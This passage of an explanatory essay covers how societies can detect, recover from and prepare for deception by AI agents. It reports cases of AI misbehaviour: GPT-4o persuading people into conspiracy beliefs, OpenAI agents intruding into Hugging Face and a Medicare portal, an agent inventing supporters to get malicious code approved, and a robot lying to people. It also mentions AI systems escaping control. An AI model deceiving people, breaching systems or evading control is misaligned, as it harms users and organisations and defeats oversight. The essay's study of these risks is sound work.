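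This effect seems more durable than the ones Hackenburg and colleagues measured, which mostly wore off. But they waited five to ten months to measure again, so the two results may not conflict. Participants in the conspiracy experiment had also agreed to a conversation. Many of the people most committed to a false belief might refuse one, especially if the offer came from a government or the company whose agent had misled them.

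Costello and a different group of colleagues tested whether the same tool can also implant false beliefs. In experiments reported in 2026, about 2,700 Americans discussed with GPT-4o a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. GPT-4o was about as good at increasing belief as at reducing it, and participants rated it more favourably when it argued for the conspiracy. OpenAI's usual safeguards made little difference.

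Two other results from those experiments weaken the objection. A corrective conversation reversed the beliefs the model had just implanted, and telling the model to use only accurate information greatly reduced its ability to promote conspiracies while leaving it able to argue against them. So the truth has some advantage in these conversations, but only if whoever controls the model tells it to be accurate, which a deceiver won't do.

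People who have been deceived can't easily tell a corrective AI system from a deceptive one. A corrective system should therefore show its sources so that users can check them elsewhere, and someone other than its operator should regularly test what it tells people. The operator might also publish the instructions it gives the model. These measures don't require users to trust AI in general, and such trust would make them easier targets for the next deceptive agent.

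### Undoing what people did

Correcting a belief doesn't reverse what someone did because of it. Some actions are easy to undo if people respond quickly, while others are permanent.

| Result of the deception | Possible remedy | When the remedy becomes harder or fails |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | Freeze and return the money | The fraudster moves it to other accounts |
| Harmful change to software | Restore the earlier version | Other people have already installed the change |
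| False record | Restore a backup and re-enter genuine changes | The backups contain the falsehood too |
| Election result | Annul it and vote again | The winner has taken office and made decisions |
| Leaked secret | Make it useless, for example by changing a password | The secret can't be changed, like a medical history |
| Death | None | Always |

An organisation can use this distinction to decide where to put its checks. It can let staff or AI agents make reversible changes quickly and correct mistakes later, but it should require independent confirmation before any irreversible change. A deceiver will try to make a reversible change permanent before anybody notices.

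Rerunning an election can only partly undo the effects of deception. In December 2024, Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the first round of a presidential election after intelligence agencies reported a coordinated online campaign for the leading candidate. Romanians voted again and elected a president in May 2025, but the country had gone months without a newly elected president, and many voters thought the court had taken away a legitimate result. If courts annul elections too readily, a deceiver could fake signs of interference to overturn an honest vote.

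Speed matters in recovering stolen payments. In July 2024, a commodity firm in Singapore sent $42.3 million to a fraudster posing as a supplier. It discovered the fraud four days later, and police working through Interpol recovered over $40 million. In March 2025, a finance director in Singapore transferred about $500,000 after a video meeting with deepfaked executives, much as the employee at Arup had done. The director became suspicious when the fraudsters asked for more, and police in Singapore and Hong Kong froze the money within days. The police chose to publicise these successes, so these cases don't show how often recovery works.

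Laws can allow more time to stop a fraudulent payment. Since October 2024, British payment firms have been able to delay a payment by up to four business days if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. Singapore requires banks to block high-risk activities for 12 hours after someone activates a new digital security token. Since July 2025, Singapore's police have also been able to restrict a person's bank transactions for 30 days at a time if they believe she is about to pay a scammer. The government introduced this power because some victims refuse to believe the police. In such cases, the bank has to limit the losses before anyone can convince the victim that she has been deceived.

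Delaying payments inconveniences honest customers. Suppose a bank holds 22 suspicious payments of £5,000, one of which is fraudulent, and the hold gives the victim a 50% chance of realising the fraud in time. Holding the payments saves £2,500 on average, so it is worthwhile if it does less than about £119 of harm to each of the 21 honest customers. Most people could wait a few days to buy a sofa, but someone who misses the deadline for a house purchase could lose far more than £119.

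Reimbursement helps a victim even when nobody can recover the money. Since October 2024, British payment firms have had to reimburse most individuals and very small businesses tricked into making a domestic bank transfer, up to £85,000 per claim. The sender's and recipient's firms each pay half, so both have a reason to stop fraud. In the first three months, victims got back 86% of the money lost in eligible cases, according to the UK's Payment Systems Regulator. Singapore's scheme, which began in December 2024, covers phishing but generally not payments that victims authorised themselves, so it would exclude many victims of a persuasive AI agent.

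Critics worry that guaranteed reimbursement makes customers careless, but the evidence so far is inconclusive. The banking association UK Finance reported that losses to this kind of fraud rose by 12% in the first half of 2025 compared with a year earlier, while cases fell by 8%. More carelessness would probably lead to more cases, but other changes could have hidden this effect. Singapore's scam losses fell by about 12% in the same half-year, before its police gained the power to restrict accounts, so that power can't explain the fall.

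Reimbursement moves the loss from the victim to the payment firms and, through their prices, to other customers, but the fraudster still has the money. A society that measured recovery only by the number of victims compensated could therefore appear to recover well while its losses to fraud grew.

### Repairing trust

People forgive a breach less readily when it involved deception. In 2006, Maurice Schweitzer, John Hershey and Eric Bradlow reported an experiment in which participants repeatedly decided whether to entrust money to a partner. Some partners first kept the money and then behaved well. Participants gradually trusted them again, and a promise to change sped this up. If the partner had also lied about what they would do, trust never fully recovered, even after a promise, an apology and a run of honest behaviour.

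Peter Kim and colleagues found in 2004 that an apology repaired trust better than a denial when someone appeared to have been incompetent, but a denial worked better when they appeared to have been dishonest. Participants seem to have taken an apology for dishonesty as evidence that the person would do it again. This gives deceivers a reason to deny a lie or describe it as a mistake.

Robots also struggle to regain trust. Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert had people work with a robot that made three mistakes, and reported in 2023 that no apology, denial, explanation or promise fully restored its perceived trustworthiness. Kantwon Rogers, Reiden Webber and Ayanna Howard tested a robot that falsely warned participants of police ahead during a simulated drive to hospital. None of the robot's responses when asked why it had lied fully repaired trust. The most effective was a simple "I'm sorry"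 that didn't admit to lying. It worked better than apologies that did, probably because some participants assumed the robot had made an error.

That result shows that restored trust alone does not prove recovery, because the response that repaired the most trust also left people least aware of what had happened. An AI agent trained to win back users' trust could learn to give such responses, and anyone who measured recovery by surveying its users about trust would count this as success.

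Trust can also recover while reliability gets worse. Suppose that before a deception, 95% of an agent's claims were true and employees accepted 90% of its claims. A year later, they again accept 90%, but only 80% are true. At least one in nine of the claims they accept is now false, so they have returned to their old habit without good reason. Refusing to rely on the agent would have been a better response, even though it would have appeared in a survey as damaged trust.

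A better measure is whether people trust a source more when it deserves it. Marchal and colleagues propose that trust in AI agents that supply knowledge should depend on properties others can verify: demonstrated competence, claims that people can test and refute, and behavior that serves the search for truth. They also want technical systems that trace where information came from. An office could apply this measure by regularly checking a sample of an agent's claims and comparing the error rate with how often staff accept its claims unchecked.

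The same applies to companies. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that Kwon apologised at the inquiry on 6 October and said OpenAI had work to do to rebuild trust. How long OpenAI takes to notify the victims of the next incident will be better evidence than the apology of whether it deserves that trust.

### Returning to a better-protected state

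An organisation that restores everything as it was also restores the weakness that the deceiver used. Suppose one attempted deception in ten succeeds against an office, and the office always needs 10 days to recover. It loses an average of one day per attempt. If it takes five extra days after the next successful deception to improve its checks, and this halves the success rate, it then loses an average of half a day per attempt. On average, the time saved makes up for the five extra days after ten more attempts. The slower recovery is better here, although it would score worse on a measure of speed alone.

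Recovery should return things like wages and deliveries to normal, but change the process that failed. Hugging Face rebuilt the affected machines and also closed the weaknesses that had let the intruder in, tightened its controls and arranged for serious alerts to reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week. In the Medicare case, the responsible minister asked for the data to be moved from the old portal to a better-protected government site, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. If a deception has pushed a whole society past a threshold, restoring the earlier conditions may not be enough to bring honesty back.

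On 16 September, OpenAI changed how it discloses incidents by publishing *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which covers cases in which its models depart from their intended goals or limits. Any employee can report a possible case. The company aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12, but it has no fixed timetable for complex ones, as reported in Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. The Hugging Face incident would have been a complex case, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026). The framework therefore sets no deadline for the kind of incident in which outsiders may most need a warning. OpenAI told the Australian inquiry that it now notifies affected parties immediately, but this commitment is also voluntary.

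Australia was considering mandatory reporting, which OpenAI said it would welcome. By late November, the government had set up a taskforce and ordered a rapid review, and planned to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027. A legal deadline could prevent another delay of several weeks between a developer discovering an incident and reporting it. The deadline would not shorten the weeks before discovery unless the law also required developers to monitor their agents.

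Organisations also waste chances to improve when they treat warnings as isolated problems. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) describes an earlier incident whose lead-up closely resembled that of the intrusion at Hugging Face. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) describes several signs that OpenAI missed or didn't act on. Organisations can learn from near misses without suffering much damage, but because the damage is small, they may feel no pressure to do so.

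A deceiver can also exploit the reforms. After one invoice fraud, frightened managers might require four signatures for every payment, and staff would soon start signing without reading. Before declaring a recovery, the managers should repeat the original deception in an authorised exercise and measure how long staff now take to notice.

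## Building and measuring resilience across a society, and its limits

Banks, courts and software projects can each prepare for deception, but someone also has to work out which preparations a whole country lacks. Researchers have proposed ways to identify these gaps, and a few governments have set up institutions to do so. People disagree more about how far such preparations can replace efforts to stop AI agents from deceiving people.

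### From a capability to its consequences

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, trace the harm from an AI system through five steps: someone develops a capability, it spreads to users, someone uses it in a risky way, an initial harm follows, and that harm has a wider impact. In one of their examples, a criminal uses AI to write personalized emails to a company's staff. The initial harm occurs when the criminal gets into the company's files, and the wider impact occurs when a foreign government buys their contents.

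Developers and regulators can intervene at the first two steps by changing what AI systems can do or who has access to them. Bernardi and colleagues call measures at the later steps "adaptation". These measures take the spread of the capability as given and try to reduce the harm that results:

- **Avoidance** makes harmful use harder or less rewarding. The company could keep its staff's contact details private, and the state could prosecute offenders.
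- **Defence** makes harmful use less likely to succeed. The company could train its staff to recognise such emails and require a colleague's approval before anyone opens sensitive files.
- **Remedy** limits the impact of the initial harm. The company could keep some false documents on its servers, so that a thief wouldn't know which ones to trust. This remedy is itself a deception.

A society adapts by repeating a cycle. It identifies and assesses risks, looks for responses and compares them, then puts the best ones into practice and measures whether they work. Bernardi and colleagues call a society resilient if it carries out this cycle well. Their definition is narrower than the usual one because it leaves out how well the society functions while it adapts.

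The cycle of adaptation has to keep up with the technology. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) estimates that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. If a country needs two years to complete a cycle, a capability that a few companies control today will be freely available for at least a year before the country has adapted. Adaptation can also take much longer, as it did with smoking, which societies took decades to act on after its dangers were widely understood.

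### Working through an election

Bernardi and colleagues apply their framework to an election in which someone uses AI to impersonate politicians or write false messages tailored to individual voters.

| Step | Possible measures | A likely difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody uses AI to mislead voters | Avoid: make election interference a crime, require proof that an account belongs to a human | Foreign operators may be beyond the reach of the law |
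| Voters believe something false | Defend: run awareness campaigns, mark where recordings came from, label or remove fakes | Private messages are hard to monitor |
| The result no longer reflects what voters want, and trust falls | Remedy: investigate openly, rerun the election in extreme cases | Nobody knows how many votes the deception changed |

Several partly effective measures can prevent a lot of harm together. If AI agents try to tell a million people the wrong polling date and 4% believe them, 40,000 people may miss the vote. If account checks block half the messages, an awareness campaign halves the share of readers who believe them, and a correction reaches half of those believers in time, that number falls to 5,000.

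This calculation assumes that the measures work independently. If the messages that get past the account checks come from the most skilled deceivers, the awareness campaign may not help against them, in which case 10,000 people would miss the vote. Either number could change the result of a close election.

Rerunning the election would then be the last resort. Bernardi and colleagues urge caution but note that Germany, India, Malawi and Serbia have all done it. Some of these precedents are only loosely relevant. The problems in Berlin included missing ballot papers, and those in Malawi included altered result sheets, which a court can examine. It's much harder to establish how many people believed a lie and would otherwise have voted differently.

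Bernardi and colleagues offer the measures in the table as illustrations and make no claim about their merits. A government could use the framework to find gaps, for example if it had spent its whole budget on awareness campaigns and had no plan for election day. It would need other evidence to decide how to fill them.

### What two international reports recommend studying

Bengio and colleagues found little concrete research on whether resilience measures work against harms from AI. They consider procedures for responding to cyberattacks relatively mature, but tools for detecting AI-generated content are still at an early stage.

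They also expect the right measures to vary with a community's language, wealth and location. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), which examines Mali and Ethiopia, notes that AI systems have less training data in some languages. This may make fully automated influence operations harder to run in those languages, but it may also weaken moderation, detection and fact-checking. The paper concludes that resilience will depend on the general health of democratic institutions and peacebuilding as well as on specific defences. If so, a detector built for English-speaking countries would be a poor substitute for a trusted local election commission.

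Resilience also tends to be underfunded because whoever pays for it receives only part of the benefit. If a bank spends £100,000 on sharing fraud warnings, saves itself £40,000 and saves other banks £200,000, it loses £60,000 even though society gains £140,000 overall. Bengio and colleagues describe remedies such as tax credits, public purchasing and liability for harm. They report that the UK AI Security Institute has offered up to £4 million in total for projects to protect societal systems, while pledges for OpenAI's Stargate computing infrastructure project come to $500 billion over four years. The OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion, but this covers other causes besides resilience.

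Casper and Mindermann summarise the priorities of more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. The 2025 edition of their report covered risk assessment, the development of safe systems, and control after release. The 2026 edition adds societal resilience as a fourth area because a growing number of incidents have shown that prevention alone is not enough.

They want researchers to develop better ways to monitor how people and companies use AI, including inside the companies that build it. They also recommend identity and reputation systems for AI agents, and shared reporting of incidents, much as competing aircraft manufacturers pool accident data. Deceivers can get around some of these tools, for example by removing a watermark. But Casper and Mindermann compare watermarks to fingerprints, which help detectives even though some criminals wear gloves.

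Schroeder and colleagues propose measures aimed more directly at deception. AI companies would submit their models to standard persuasion tests, platforms would run swarm detectors, and governments would fund an "AI Influence Observatory" to publish incident data. The observatory could be especially valuable because it would produce evidence about the other measures.

These are mostly proposals for research or policy, and following them would not guarantee that a society becomes harder to deceive. Casper and Mindermann also point out that building resilience benefits from repeated practice but offers few opportunities for it, so they recommend learning as much as possible from today's smaller incidents.

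### Institutions already at work

Sweden set up its Psychological Defence Agency in January 2022 to identify and counter foreign attempts to mislead the public. The agency also helps other authorities, companies and citizens resist them. One early test was a campaign claiming that Swedish social services kidnap Muslim children, which the agency publicly called disinformation.

The agency was created partly to improve coordination. Statskontoret, which advises the Swedish government on public administration, had mapped the work of 168 authorities. Only just over a third saw themselves as part of the country's psychological defence, according to Regeringen's *En ny myndighet för psykologiskt försvar* (2018), the directive for an inquiry into creating the agency. Many others did relevant work, such as informing people about democracy and emergency preparedness, but didn't connect it with psychological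 defence.

When the inquiry proposed a new agency, Statskontoret agreed that coordination should improve but said it lacked the information to judge whether Sweden needed one. NATO StratCom COE, a research centre on strategic communications, has since assessed the education and courses offered by the agency, Myndigheten för psykologiskt försvar. The agency also assesses its own results in its annual report, *Årsredovisning 2025* (2026). But good courses don't necessarily make the public harder to deceive. A stronger test would be to train municipalities in a random order and compare how trained and untrained staff respond to the same simulated deception.

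The agency's focus on foreign influence protects domestic debate from government interference, but it may not suit the task of countering AI agents. Officials might need weeks to discover who controls a swarm of agents. An agent that deceives people because of how a company trained it may have no hostile government behind it.

Detecting a campaign doesn't stop it. In February 2024, Viginum, the French agency that monitors foreign digital interference, exposed 193 websites belonging to the network now known as "Pravda". The network kept growing, and Schroeder and colleagues later used it as their example of an attempt to contaminate AI models' training data.

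Taiwan relies more on volunteers. Members of g0v, a community of civic-minded programmers, launched the fact-checking service Cofacts in 2016. People forward a suspicious message to its chatbot on LINE, the country's main messaging app. If someone has already reported a similar message, the chatbot returns the existing reply. Otherwise, the message goes on a public list for volunteers to investigate.

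Cofacts can help with messages in private chats, which crowd notes on public posts can't reach. In 2023, Andy Zhao and Mor Naaman compared it with professional fact-checkers in Taiwan and found that its volunteers usually responded faster, with comparable accuracy. Their findings don't show how much the service reduces false beliefs across the country.

The service works best when many people receive the same message. If one investigation takes 30 minutes and 1,000 people forward the same rumour, each request needs about two seconds of volunteers' time. If an AI agent writes a different message to each person, 1,000 requests could need 500 hours. Volunteers could reduce the work by grouping messages that make the same claim, but this would be harder if the agent also adapted its claims to each conversation.

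### Measuring preparedness

Sweden's agency and Taiwan's volunteers each depend on local conditions, so the United Kingdom couldn't copy them and expect the same results. Some researchers therefore try to measure what a country already has. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) sorts indicators into three groups. "Vulnerability" covers conditions that make harm more likely, such as heavy reliance on digital services. "Coping capacity" covers resources for responding to a shock, and "adaptive capacity" covers longer-term measures to reduce future harm.

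The prototype covers cyberattacks and chemical and biological attacks, but not manipulation or deception. A version for deception might measure how many people have no offline way to contact their bank, how quickly banks can freeze a payment, and how many organisations rehearse working without AI.

In a trial using public data on Australia, Gandhi and colleagues found several weaknesses, such as gaps in the cybersecurity workforce. They did not calculate an overall score. Without an ideal level of resilience or comparable scores for other countries, they could not say whether Australia was resilient enough.

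In *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience*, Simons, Saeri and colleagues (2026) adapted the framework to companies that supply AI agents. Their 16 indicators include whether a company can quickly halt an agent, keeps records of its behaviour, repairs the harm it causes and discloses incidents. They searched 21 public documents from Microsoft and matched 142 excerpts to these indicators.

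The documents were strongest where resilience fitted Microsoft's product strategy, for example on verifying agents' identities. They were weaker where it could conflict with commercial interests, such as on duties to shut agents down in an emergency or to compensate people the agents harm. Simons and colleagues stress that these findings show only what Microsoft discloses, which may understate or overstate what it does.

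One proposed test is whether companies with better coverage have fewer or less severe incidents. The test could easily mislead, because disclosing incidents is one of the indicators. A company that improved its disclosure would have more recorded incidents even if its agents behaved no worse.

Experience with pandemics shows how hard it is to know which indicators matter. In 2019, the Global Health Security Index, one of the sources for the Australian trial, ranked the United States first and Britain second for preparedness. Both countries then had many deaths from COVID-19. Jorge Ledesma and colleagues reported in 2023 that countries with higher scores had fewer excess deaths after adjusting for age and under-reporting, so the index may have been useful even though its two top-ranked countries did badly.

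Thomas Bollyky and colleagues analysed 177 countries in 2022 and found that trust in government and in other people was more clearly associated with low infection rates than preparedness indices were. Trust would be difficult to use as an indicator of resilience to deception, because it helps people accept a correction but also makes a deceiver's first message more believable.

### Exercises and recovery curves

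Exercises measure what people do under pressure, which a list of plans and resources can't show. With permission and safeguards, a government team could use AI agents to impersonate ministers and record how long officials take to notice, warn the public and restore normal work. But the exercise would be safer and shorter than a real attack, and participants who knew about it would be unusually alert.

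Exercises also achieve little if nobody acts on the results. In 2016, British officials rehearsed their response to a severe flu pandemic in an exercise called Cygnus and concluded that the country's preparations were insufficient. The public inquiry into COVID-19 later found that the government had failed to act on many of the lessons.

Engineers often measure resilience by plotting how well a system works over time and calculating how much performance it loses before it recovers. Michel Bruneau and colleagues proposed this for earthquakes in 2003. If *Q*(*t*) is performance at time *t*, as a percentage of normal, and the system takes from time 0 to time *T* to recover, then

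loss = ∫₀ᵀ (100 − *Q*(*t*)) d*t*

A fall to 60% with a steady recovery over 10 days gives a loss of ½ × 40 × 10, or 200 percentage-point days. A fall to 90% with a steady recovery over 40 days gives the same loss. A hospital might survive the smaller fall but not the larger one, so two falls with the same total can differ in the way that matters most.

The choice of *Q* matters even more with deception. Suppose AI agents trick a benefits agency into sending 4% of its payments to fraudsters. The agency discovers this after 60 days and stops the false payments immediately. But while it checks its records, the share of payments it makes on time falls to 70% of normal, then recovers steadily over 10 days.

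| Measure of performance | Loss before discovery | Loss after discovery |
|---|---|---|
| Payments made on time | 0 | ½ × 30 × 10 = 150 |
| Payments made to the right person | 4 × 60 = 240 | 0 |

On a measure of punctuality alone, the agency would have scored higher if it had never discovered the fraud. A resilience curve for deception therefore has to track whether the system does the right thing, and investigators may have to reconstruct the early part of the curve afterwards.

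Nobody has yet shown that indicators, exercises or recovery curves predict how well a society will perform against AI deception. Researchers have few well-documented attacks to compare, and they know least about the ones that nobody noticed. A recovery curve also describes a past attack, which may differ from the next one. A deceiver who learns what the indicators or exercises cover can use a method they don't cover.

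Researchers could first test resilience scores on organisations by scoring 30 of them, subjecting each to the same authorised deception some months later, and seeing whether the high scorers recovered better. The correlation between score and recovery would need to be at least about 0.36 to be unlikely to have arisen by chance. The researchers should then repeat the test with a different kind of deception, since resilience to one kind may not carry over to another.

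### The case for resilience

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made the classic argument for resilience in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He contrasted anticipation, which means predicting and preventing dangers, with resilience, the capacity to cope with dangers once they appear. He argued that trying to prevent every imaginable danger would waste resources on many that never happen and stop societies from learning through small failures, whereas knowledge, wealth and good communications can help with almost any danger.

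Suppose there are 100 possible dangers, three of which will actually happen and do one unit of damage each. A government can either prevent ten dangers completely or build a general reserve that halves the damage from any danger. The reserve saves 1.5 units. Preventing ten dangers chosen at random saves only 0.3 units on average, since each of the three has a one in ten chance of being among them. Prevention saves more only if the government can choose well enough that each real danger has a better than even chance of being among the ten.

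Wildavsky accepted anticipation, or preventing harm before it happens, for dangers that people understand and can predict. Deception by AI agents includes both predictable and unpredictable dangers. Banks already know that fraudsters clone voices, but few people would have predicted in 2024 that an agent taking a cybersecurity test would invent supporters to get malicious code approved.

Bernardi and colleagues also argue that AI becomes harder to control as developers multiply, because it becomes more likely that one of them will release a system without safeguards or let someone steal it. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more to train in 2020, and two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained models with more computing power than GPT-3.

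If each developer independently had a 95% chance of preventing serious misuse, the chance that all of them would succeed would be 86% with three developers and 23% with 29. Safeguards can also block useful work, as Hugging Face's investigators found when AI services wouldn't process evidence of an attack.

Defenders of prevention can reply that a few companies still build the newest and most capable systems, and that controlling those systems gives everyone else time to prepare, even if the same capability later spreads. Bernardi and colleagues agree that rules for the most advanced systems may remain workable, and recommend releasing such systems in stages to give society more time to adapt. The argument from numbers is therefore a strong reason not to rely on prevention forever, but it gives little reason to avoid using it now.

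Jackson argues that resilience could also make a country more competitive, because the benefit that matters is what remains after subtracting the damage from accidents and misuse. If one country gains 100 units a year from AI but loses 40, its net benefit is 60 a year. Another country that starts two years later, gains 90 and loses only 10 has a net benefit of 80 a year, and its total catches up eight years after the first country started. These numbers are only illustrative, and the argument depends on the damage being both large and avoidable. But it gives governments a reason to invest in resilience even if they care mainly about outcompeting other countries.

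### The case for prevention first

Bernardi and colleagues acknowledge that a harm left unchecked, even temporarily, could cause permanent damage. In the example with 100 dangers, suppose that one of the three that happen does 20 units of irreversible damage, which the general reserve can't reduce. The reserve then reduces total damage by only one unit. Preventing ten dangers at random reduces it by 2.2 units on average, so prevention is the better choice even if the government has no idea which dangers to choose.

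Wildavsky's supporters could answer that excessive caution can also cause irreversible losses, such as deaths that a delayed medicine would have prevented. They could add that societies can make some losses reversible, for instance by delaying large payments. But societies can't delay every decision or reverse a death. Officials can often tell which outcomes would be irreversible without foreseeing the deception that might cause them. For example, they can stop AI agents from changing patients' doses on their own, even if they don't know how an agent might deceive a hospital.

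A second worry is that sufficiently skilled deceivers may defeat every check, as they do in some population models. Those models assume that honest members have to detect the deception, but a spending limit or a required second signature restricts what one deceived person can do, however convincing the lie. Such limits are probably the best answer, but they fail if the deceiver can also persuade whoever sets them.

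The third objection, raised by Simons and colleagues, is that talk of resilience can make technological change seem inevitable and leave the people affected to adjust. They found some support for this in Microsoft's documents, where guidance on recommended use shifted responsibility for safe deployment to customers.

Resilience can weaken a developer's reasons to prevent harm. For example, a developer might be able to spend £1 million to stop its agent from deceiving people and causing £5 million of losses. If the developer has to pay only a tenth of the losses, doing nothing costs it £500,000, which is less than the cost of prevention. If banks and victims then learn to recover half their money, the developer's share falls to £250,000. Prevention would still prevent £2.5 million of losses to society, but the developer would have even less reason to pay for it.

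Better rules could fix this, perhaps by making the developer cover all losses that aren't recovered and part of the cost of recovering the rest. Britain's reimbursement rules already place a similar duty on payment firms, but not on AI developers. Liability is also difficult to enforce when nobody knows who built or controlled an agent.

Road safety, often cited as a precedent for adaptation, supports the case for both changing people's behaviour and requiring manufacturers to make safer products. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, a plain-language essay on the framework, notes that road deaths began to fall around 1970 although the number of vehicles kept growing. Speed limits, awareness campaigns and changing attitudes to drink-driving helped, as did the seatbelts, airbags and crumple zones that manufacturers had to build into cars. Only telling pedestrians to be more careful would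 probably have saved far fewer lives.

Resilience can also make prevention possible. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) recommends preparing society for the harm that might result from shutting down or restricting critical infrastructure when AI systems escape control. Similarly, if a government discovers that the agents paying its pensions are deceiving it, it can switch them off only if it has another way to make the payments.

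### Is the threat overstated?

Some researchers think that both sides exaggerate the danger. In *Don't Panic (Yet)* (2025), Felix Simon and Sacha Altay argued that fears about generative AI and elections went beyond the evidence. In the earlier *Misinformation reloaded?*, written with Hugo Mercier, they argued that misinformation is already plentiful, so more of it has little effect unless people want it and pay attention to it. Better fakes may also add little, because a false story can succeed without being technically sophisticated.

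The 2024 elections gave this view some support. The Alan Turing Institute identified only 27 viral cases of AI-generated disinformation or deepfakes in Britain's general election and the French and European elections combined. The sceptics also think alarm does harm, because constant warnings may lead people to doubt accurate news and may give governments an excuse to restrict speech.

This is a serious objection to broad awareness campaigns, some of which have made people more sceptical of everything. It applies much less to spending limits, backups or second signatures, which don't require the public to be afraid. These measures also help with ordinary fraud and honest mistakes, so they would be useful even if the sceptics were right.

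The sceptics' evidence is mostly about public content and elections, so it is less relevant to an AI agent that talks privately with one employee for a week, or one that deceives other agents to finish a task. The experiments in which AI systems out-argued champion debaters are newer than the sceptics' arguments. The sceptics can fairly reply that the effects in those experiments mostly faded within months and that participants had agreed to take part.

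### Evidence that could settle the dispute

Better incident reports would help decide between Wildavsky and his critics. For each serious deception, investigators could record whether anyone had predicted that kind of failure, whether a known measure would have stopped it, and how much of the damage was permanent. Casper and Mindermann say existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, which favours prevention, but they don't give a count. Because warnings look clearer in hindsight, researchers should collect predictions in advance and later check how many of the deceptions that occurred had been predicted.

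The reports should also name the models involved. If most of the damage comes from the agents of a few large companies, controlling those companies will remain effective. If it comes mainly from modified open-weight models, Bernardi and colleagues' argument becomes much stronger. The best-documented incidents of 2026 involved leading companies' models, but those companies also receive the most scrutiny.

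Governments could repeat the same exercises with each new generation of AI agents to learn whether deceivers are improving faster than society's defences. If call-backs and independent records keep stopping the same share of deceptions, resilience can provide much of the protection. If that share falls steadily, the case for restricting the agents themselves becomes stronger.

The sceptics' claim is harder to test, because a low count could mean that deceptive agents are rare or that they are good at hiding. Ecologists deal with a similar problem by marking some animals and seeing how many they catch again. A platform could let researchers create 100 harmless fake accounts run by AI agents. If its detectors found 20 of these and 500 real deceptive accounts, the platform could estimate that it had about 2,500 deceptive accounts. If the real ones were half as easy to find as the researchers'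 accounts, the true number would be about 5,000.

Even an accurate count wouldn't show how much harm the accounts did. For fraud, reimbursement claims measure the harm fairly directly, especially if banks record whether an AI agent was involved. For political manipulation, a platform could remove suspected swarms earlier in some randomly chosen regions than in others, then compare what people in the two groups of regions believe several months later. If removing swarms earlier made no measurable difference in several large trials, governments would have good reason to spend the money on something else.
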